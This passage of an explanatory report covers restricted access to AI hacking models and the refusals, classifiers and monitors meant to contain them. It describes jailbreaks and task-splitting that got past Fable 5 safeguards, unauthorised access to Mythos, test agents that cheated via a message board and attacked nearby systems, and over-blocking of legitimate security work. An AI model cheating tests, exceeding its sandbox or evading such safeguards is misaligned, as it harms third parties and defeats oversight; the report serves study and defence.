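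Other ways of improving tests carry the same risk. Models show abilities with large token budgets that they don't show with small ones, but OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. Checking that every task has a solution removes one reason to cheat, but this is impossible for some of the most informative tests, such as searches for new flaws in current software, where nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find.

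Testers can avoid some of this conflict. They have to remove refusals and classifiers because these hide what a model can do, but they can keep some limits on where it acts. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack nearby systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI would also need to show that the models still score as well on the tasks. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July, so outsiders can't tell what limits it set.

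Testers can also replace the live internet with stored copies of websites and software. A model confined to these copies can't harm strangers, but it may notice that they are artificial and behave differently. Confinement can also fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

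Testers could widen access in steps, as developers do with releases, starting offline and allowing the live internet only under close supervision. OpenAI's expert-supervised trials of Astra came close to this last step. Experts can supervise a trial on two targets, but they can't watch the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in July.

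## Who gets restricted access, and on what terms?

A developer that limits access to a model's full hacking ability has to choose who gets it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that look after widely used software, while OpenAI let companies and individual security workers apply for versions of its models with looser safeguards. The two programmes have since become much more alike, and both now have tiers, with quick checks for ordinary defensive work and stricter ones for people who write exploits.

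### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most make operating systems, browsers, chips, network equipment or security products. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

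Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own systems, examine finished programs without the source code, and secure the computers and phones on their networks. They could also run penetration tests, which are attacks carried out with the system owner's permission to see how an intruder might get in. The 40 or so additional organisations could scan open-source code as well as their own.

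Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or $2 million each if divided equally among 50 organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash, which, unlike credits, can pay maintainers' wages. Of this, $2.5 million went to the open-source security projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

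On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new organisations came from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

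Even 200 organisations was far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic, in the same announcement, said would probably need the most advanced tools. In a May update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had explained that it could not simply release the model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

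A week after the expansion, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough to release Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. The price fell to $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's security capabilities more widely available through its security partners' products. It also set up a $35 million fund, again in usage credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

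Access could also depend on an organisation's country. After the June release, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1, a later version, was at first open only to some verified American organisations, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

### Anthropic's application route

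Until October, Anthropic ran two schemes. Glasswing gave a few chosen organisations access to Mythos, while the Cyber Verification Program let vetted security professionals use the public Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October, Anthropic combined them into one programme with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). All three tiers include Mythos, but they differ in how much security work the classifiers allow.

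The conditions are set out in a help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and exploit development. (A red team plays the attacker to test its own or a client's defences.) Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people each. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but has been taking longer because of high demand.
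- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. It covers up to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

To qualify for the top tier, a company must show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, and list the work that Red Team Access would still block. Running a power grid is not enough, and Anthropic considers the lowest tier suitable for most infrastructure operators. Existing Glasswing members, however, move to the top tier. If the limit of 25 people applies to them, it will be tight for a company the size of Microsoft.

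### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 so that its classifiers would block less of the work of verified people and organisations. In May, access had three levels: everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, approved defenders could use it with fewer refusals, and a smaller group could try GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview.

An example OpenAI published in May shows how the access levels differed. A user asks for code that demonstrates a known flaw so they can check that a repair works. The ordinary model refuses or offers a harmless alternative, while the version for approved defenders writes the code. When the user asks to run it against a live server, that version offers only defensive checks, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack tool and tries it on a local test service.

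OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August, three days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for people who write exploits or test defences. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced frequent refusals from the leading companies' models.

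Blue removed the system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking. The model itself was unchanged and still refused most of the riskiest requests, as it had been trained to do. Red therefore offered a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

#### The specialised models

OpenAI's cyber models began as more permissive versions of its ordinary ones, starting with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. OpenAI wrote in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more skilled. It released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, with tools for patching, on 22 June (*Daybreak*, 2026).

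GPT-5.6-Cyber was the first model that OpenAI described as having extra training in finding zero-days and chaining exploits together. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, on ExploitGym, but Sol still performed best under ExploitBench's standard limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. In OpenAI's own research, the model found two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that could be exploited together, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that could give an ordinary user greater control of the machine.

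According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber, introduced on 5 November, outperforms even Astra on most security tasks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6-Cyber*, gives the model's ExploitGym score as 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and says OpenAI rates the new model Critical.

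In May, the restricted programme gave approved customers a model that refused fewer requests than the public one but was hardly more capable. In November, it gave them abilities that the public model lacked, which made a stolen account more valuable.

OpenAI therefore gave fewer people access to GPT-6 Cyber. A select group of Red customers got it first, and the rest were to follow over the coming weeks. Even organisations that already have Red need separate approval, and API requests must come from an approved network address.

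The model can also cause harm when its user means well, as the July incidents showed. OpenAI emphasises in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. For software that runs commands on a user's machine, OpenAI also recommends a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen.

#### What Blue users get

OpenAI had promised to give Blue members a less restricted Astra after its September release. By late autumn, only Red members could use that version, according to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak. Blue members still had the same safeguards as everyone else on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. They got fewer refusals only on older or less capable models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI was testing Astra with some Blue members, and expanded those tests in November, according to Shao.

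Red also became more exclusive. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. By the autumn, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had access to Red as an exception.

### How applicants prove who they are

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also verifies identity, requires individuals to be at least 18, and considers whether the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

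For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence of experience. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a public record crediting it with finding a recent flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent reference or an anonymised test report. A company's own red team must provide proof of an established security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. These rules favour established firms. A talented newcomer can still apply for Defense Access, but it doesn't include help with writing exploits.

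Much of the vetting relies on the applicant's word. Anthropic can look up a company in a public register, but applicants only have to attest that they meet its security requirements. OpenAI also uses legal attestations. A passport shows who someone is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular server, and the model usually can't verify that either. The checks may deter fraud mainly because the company has the real name of any verified customer who lies.

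Both companies pay close attention to how people sign in. A thief can reuse a stolen password or a code sent by text message, but a hardware security key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page can't capture anything useful. OpenAI announced that individuals in Daybreak would need such a key from 1 September, and gave existing users until 1 October. Their accounts also no longer allow password sign-in or ordinary recovery by email, so someone who loses every key may lose the account.

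Anthropic already requires a phishing-resistant sign-in for its two higher tiers, and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on 15 December. Until then, Defense Access customers may use API keys (passwords that let a program call the model) if the keys expire within seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. Organisations in the higher tiers must also do background checks, use devices they control, and limit which outside systems those devices can reach.

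### What stays blocked

Approval loosens the safeguards but does not remove all of them. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its biology safeguards also stay on, because approval for security work doesn't show that someone should get help with pathogens.

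OpenAI wrote in May that it still blocked approved users from stealing credentials, hiding in a system, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. That boundary had moved by August, when OpenAI gave the example of a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the login data saved in a browser. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, and GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A red team with permission to test company laptops might need such a tool, but a thief could use it to take over accounts, so at this level OpenAI has to rely more on knowing who is asking than on judging the request.

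Both companies also restrict what approved organisations can sell. Anthropic lets a security firm use the model for clients once Anthropic has approved the service, but clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Firms can also apply to build defensive products on the model if customers can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts, because these could let people it has never checked use the restricted model.

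### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched a similar programme on 2 September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners worldwide, with priority given to governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms. Partners received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised model that Google says is much cheaper to run than the largest models, and CodeMender, a system that finds flaws and writes fixes. Shao reports that by November Google had also begun offering vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

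Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Only an organisation's own security, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the model, and the organisation can't share or resell access. Fairwind differs somewhat from the other two programmes because it offers a packaged system, so customers can start fixing code without building their own tools around a model.

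| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Project Glasswing, combined with the Cyber Verification Program in October | Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Fairwind |
| Who applies | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Organisations, and individuals for Blue | Governments, Google Cloud customers and security partners |
| Who decides | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Google |
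| Number admitted | About 200 organisations in Glasswing by June | No total in its published terms | More than 650 partners by September |
| What is unlocked | Mythos models, with safeguards that depend on the tier | Fewer refusals on some general models (Blue), plus newer models and specialised ones (Red) | Gemini cyber models, and Gemini 4 Argon for vetted defenders |
| Monitoring | Anthropic stores data and can have staff review flagged activity, with some exemptions | OpenAI monitors use | Partners must track their employees' access and use |
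| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview, $10 and $50 for Mythos 5 | $20 and $100 for GPT-6 Cyber | Not listed on the programme page |

At these prices, a job in which the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $375 with Mythos Preview, $150 with Mythos 5 and $300 with GPT-6 Cyber. The real differences could be larger or smaller, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same work. The figure for GPT-6 Cyber comes from TrustList.

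### A few custodians or thousands of applicants?

Anthropic's original design makes sense because one patch from a browser maker protects everyone who installs it. Companies that maintain important software also usually have specialists who can judge the model's findings. With 50 partners, Anthropic could speak to each one directly, which would be impossible with 50,000.

But these partners can fix only the code they control. Neither Microsoft nor the Linux Foundation will repair a hospital's badly configured firewall, or an appointment system that a local contractor wrote for it fifteen years ago. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability only 200 organisations have "barely moves the needle" for the industry. Independent researchers look at software that no large company cares about.

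OpenAI's approach can reach these people, but its vetting is weaker, because a company can't investigate thousands of applicants as carefully as it can 50. Tiers are a reasonable compromise, because most defenders don't need a model that writes complete exploits. A hospital's security team can do a lot with a model that helps it read alerts, check configurations and test patches.

Another option is to give defenders the results without the model. In June OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects turn findings into fixes. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects joined, including Python and cURL. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a related scheme in which security companies and consultancies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare use the models to protect their customers without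 giving those customers access. In October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans enrolled open-source projects for free.

With this arrangement, a small project doesn't need a red team or a hardware key, and a dishonest customer can't point the model at someone else's server. But the customer has to trust an outsider with its code, and often has to pay for the outsider's time. The list of flaws is also dangerous if it leaks before anyone has fixed them.

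The companies still differ over which model a lone researcher can use. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 even in Defense Access and relies on classifiers to block exploit development. OpenAI doesn't loosen the safeguards on its newest models for Blue. Anthropic's choice gives individuals more help, but someone who got around that tier's classifiers could also do more damage.

### Access programmes as targets

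*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. They used that person's access and leaked information about how Anthropic had set up earlier models to guess where to find the new one. They had used it regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

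The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, the company said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. Anthropic's wording suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the problem from journalists. If so, its monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorised use.

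Better vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have prevented this, because the outsiders came in through a contractor. David Lindner, the head of security at the software security firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". Lindner thought thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, and that China must already have got in too. The claim about China is a guess, but the number of people matters. Even with a limit of 25 users each, 200 organisations could have 5,000 users in all. Suppose each has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing the account to a thief. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is

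1 − 0.9995^5,000 ≈ 92%

With 100 users it would be about 5%. A programme for "a few" large companies can therefore have nearly as many weak points as one for thousands of individuals. Large companies may protect their accounts better, but whoever runs either kind of programme should expect unauthorised people to gain access to some accounts.

Several of the later rules limit what a thief or insider could do. A hardware key makes an account harder to steal. If an organisation exceeds its number of seats, Anthropic cuts off the whole organisation until it is back within the limit, which gives administrators a reason to remove people who no longer need access. A client that hires outside testers can't share its access with them, so the testing firm has to apply for its own. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and an approved company must switch it on for particular staff or projects.

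None of this stops an approved employee from using a company laptop and the right key to look for flaws in a competitor's systems. Only monitoring is likely to reveal that, and monitoring requires records. Anthropic normally keeps data on everyone in its programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the models internally with no data retention. Anthropic is also developing a system that lets eligible customers store the records on infrastructure they control. OpenAI doesn't include zero data retention with Daybreak, and customers who have it must set up separate safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Companies with secret source code have good reasons to ask for such exemptions, but misuse inside those companies may be the hardest to detect.

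## How can a model be released to everyone with its hacking ability held back?

Most people who pay for a model like Fable or Astra want help with programming, writing or research, and will never ask for an exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest models to the public while trying to keep the hacking skills out of reach. The skills are still in the model, but the companies train it to refuse some requests, screen what users ask and what the model writes, and intervene when either looks like part of an attack. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, because anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the screening.

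### One model, two products

The Hacker News (2026) described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as two products built on the same model, with the same capabilities but a difference in a layer of classifiers. On Fable 5, the classifiers check each exchange. When they flag a request as related to hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to move a shop's billing system to a newer programming language. Fable 5 does the work. If she then notices a bug that might let a stranger take over the server and asks for code to prove that it can, Opus 4.8 answers instead. A Glasswing partner who asks Mythos 5 for the same code gets an answer from Mythos 5, which is stronger than Opus 4.8.

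This fallback is less annoying than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. As long as the classifiers work, it also limits the hacking help available to the public to roughly what Opus 4.8 already offered. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. That figure includes people who never do security work, so a security team could have been interrupted far more often. It also doesn't separate justified fallbacks from mistaken ones.

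When Anthropic ran hacking benchmarks on Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked outright, the model made no progress. But the benchmarks didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards, which a real attacker would make. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as any prompt or program that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could catch people before they used one on a large scale.

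### Where Anthropic draws the line

Some requests are obviously harmless and others obviously criminal, but much security work is neither. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it had trained Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
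| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, repairing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the classifiers also catch harmless requests. If they blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous, a dangerous request in innocent wording would get through. Anthropic therefore sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra range of blocked requests the "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also makes small failures less serious, since a user who barely gets past the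 classifiers will usually get help with something that was probably harmless.

Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the US export controls that took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the comparison with weaker models is a sensible test, because a jailbreak matters much less if it gives attackers only what they can easily get elsewhere.

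Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor but still trained a new classifier that blocked it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### What changed by November

Anthropic started with broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same choice in biology, where waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called this approach "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to go to Opus 4.8 over time.

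At first, Anthropic also hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what it blocks, so a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Anthropic apologised and called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

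Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, allowed more security work. Anyone could now ask it to look for flaws in source code, but the classifiers still blocked requests to do the same with compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that people who search compiled programs are more often attackers without access to the source. The distinction is useful for commercial software, but attackers can read an open-source project's code as easily as its maintainers can.

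The screening on Fable 5.1 has two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and flags anything that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines each flagged exchange, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests.

Because the classifiers had fired consistently across all its hacking benchmarks, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 at hacking and did not publish separate scores for it. That conclusion can't hold for finding flaws in source code, because Fable 5.1 now answers those requests itself.

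Some users could expect about 60% fewer security-related interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. The classifiers were still more likely to interrupt people than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, which is less skilled at hacking.

Anthropic kept the two names when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The products differed less than they had in June, because by then Mythos also had classifiers, whose strictness depended on the customer's access tier.

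### Astra's layers

OpenAI sells Astra under one name and adjusts its safeguards to the account. In Astra's system card, OpenAI describes several layers of protection against misuse:

1. Astra itself refuses requests that OpenAI's policy prohibits. OpenAI trained it partly in simulated tasks based on real security-related use, so that it would avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.
2. For accounts that seem to pose a higher risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use requests that it would normally answer.
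3. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns hacking. Some of these checks read the model's internal activity while it writes. In higher-risk uses, the system can pause an answer partway through until another check has finished.
4. A slower reasoning model examines what the fast classifier has flagged, decides what kind of threat it is, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For users outside the trusted access programme, it also blocks large-scale searches for flaws and the chaining of exploits.
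5. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly cause concern. It can monitor them more closely, tighten their safeguards, ask the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban them.

The fast classifier runs first and filters out most of the traffic, which saves money and time compared with running a slow reasoning model on every conversation. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Separate training matters for hacking too, because a second layer adds little if it fails on the same requests as the first.

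A separate monitor looks for harmful actions by Astra that the user didn't ask for. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. But it runs while Astra works instead of approving each step beforehand, so Astra could do some damage before the monitor stops it.

OpenAI measured how much the misuse safeguards hold back by giving Astra defensive security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue, the access level for approved defenders:

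| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. The model's underlying skill is the same in both Astra columns, so the difference between 2.4% and 92% comes from the safeguards, which can therefore hold back an ability that the model has. However, the tasks represent legitimate work, so the safeguards also prevent an ordinary customer from doing most of this work with Astra.

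On a separate set of advanced hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Blue. The results are for a version that most Blue members still could not use by late autumn.

### How well do the safeguards hold?

In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers, so the results measure only the first layer. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance can't explain the difference, although the choice of jailbreaks may have favoured Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

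The four outside teams that found no serious jailbreak tested the layers together. A jailbreak counted only if it got Astra to do something the policy prohibits and Astra could still do the task well. The second condition matters because a trick that gets past the safeguards can also make the model worse at hacking. The teams used part of ExploitBench for a first check and the full benchmark to measure any loss of skill.

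OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks, but they had the advantage of seeing Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. They also had a lot of computing power, and one part of their automated search used about 200,000 hours of graphics chip time just to run the model under attack. The outside teams' failure is therefore good evidence that serious jailbreaks are hard to find, but weak evidence that none exist. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

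Outside testers got broadly similar results with Fable 5.1. The security firm 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics, and got useful answers on two of the dual-use topics.

Results from different companies are hard to compare because each company decides what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has drafted a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

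Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before it was known would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner can detect the flaw. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 at the highest level, but a jailbreak's score can also rise if it works on a later, more capable model that gives the attacker much more help.

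### Why harmless users get interrupted

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a model handles a million security-related sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier detects 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

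The classifier catches 95 attackers, misses five and interrupts 9,999 legitimate sessions. The share of flagged sessions that are malicious is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

so more than 99 of every 100 interruptions affect someone who meant no harm. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published the real share of malicious sessions. The result would be similar for any classifier with a false-alarm rate much higher than the share of attackers.

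In the same example, suppose a fast classifier flags 99 of the malicious sessions and 5% of the legitimate ones, or 49,995. A slower classifier then examines only the flagged sessions, about 5% of the traffic. If it blocks 96% of the malicious sessions it sees and 20% of the legitimate ones, the system again blocks 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 legitimate ones. Compared with blocking everything the fast classifier flags, this spares almost 40,000 legitimate sessions but lets four more malicious ones through.

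A developer that wants to stop those four attackers has to widen the safety margin again, giving up about 10,000 legitimate sessions for each attacker stopped. This may be worth it if a single attacker could disable a hospital network, but it is much harder to justify if the attacker could get the same help from another company's model. The right margin depends on how much harm the model could add, which is why Anthropic used a wider one for Fable than for less capable models.

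In June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that its safeguards were too broad. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because the safeguards interrupted their work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no direct connection to security.

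The best defence of this approach is that the public would otherwise have had to wait for the model. Thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a customer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 should compare Fable with having only Opus, since Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos. This is convincing for a programmer who sees an occasional fallback, but much less so for a penetration tester, because Fable 5 was meant to block most of that person's work.

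The companies' figures for false alarms can also be misleading. In the example, a false alarm is any interruption of a person who means no harm. Anthropic counts a block as a false alarm only if its policy would allow the request. If Fable blocks a professional who is writing an exploit to test her employer's server, Anthropic counts the block as correct. Better classifiers can reduce mistakes about what someone is asking for, but this user will still be blocked unless the policy changes or she gets access to a less restricted version.

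Looking at a whole account instead of one session can improve accuracy. Suppose OpenAI reviewed every account with at least three flags in 20 sessions. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1% of legitimate sessions, only about one legitimate account in 1,000 would reach three flags, while almost every persistent attacker would. But false alarms are not independent, because someone like a malware analyst does similar work every day and may trigger the same classifier every time. The rule would therefore wrongly select security professionals for review especially often. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and points legitimate defenders to its trusted access programme. Companies that build services on Astra can also label each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service.

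### Hidden intent and divided tasks

A classifier can use only the information it has, and a request often doesn't reveal the user's intent. A thief and a consultant with a signed contract may ask about the same server in the same words. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. Better language understanding can't fully solve this problem, because a thief can also claim to have a contract.

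A developer can hold back a model's hacking ability by limiting what users can ask it to do. In August, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its tool for scanning code, on Mythos 5. Customers choose the code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They can't write their own instructions to Mythos 5, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit. This makes the user's intent less important, though an attacker could still use the list against other people who run the same code.

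Attackers can also divide a task into steps that look harmless. OpenAI's analysis of possible threats includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Each classifier decision could be correct under the policy even if the combined steps amount to an attack. OpenAI therefore tries to assess the whole operation, and its monitoring covers more context for high-risk users.

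Testers from Trajectory Labs demonstrated the problem on Fable 5.1. They spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. Anthropic reviewed 11 sessions that the testers had reported as possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy allowed, without showing Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Six of these ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four succeeded only with help from a second, weaker model.

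This is a modest result for an attacker. The flaws were well known, the work took a lot of human effort, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved much the same. A permitted step that no other model could do, such as finding a very obscure flaw, would be more worrying. Anthropic tried to block such searches on Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 allows searches for flaws in source code.

A company can recognise an attack spread over many requests only if it keeps records and connects them. In June, Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to find such attacks. These records can't reveal a plan that takes longer than 30 days, and someone with several accounts may look like several unrelated customers. If the attacker also uses another company's model for some of the steps, neither company has a record of the whole attack.

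## Do defenders use the head start to fix flaws?

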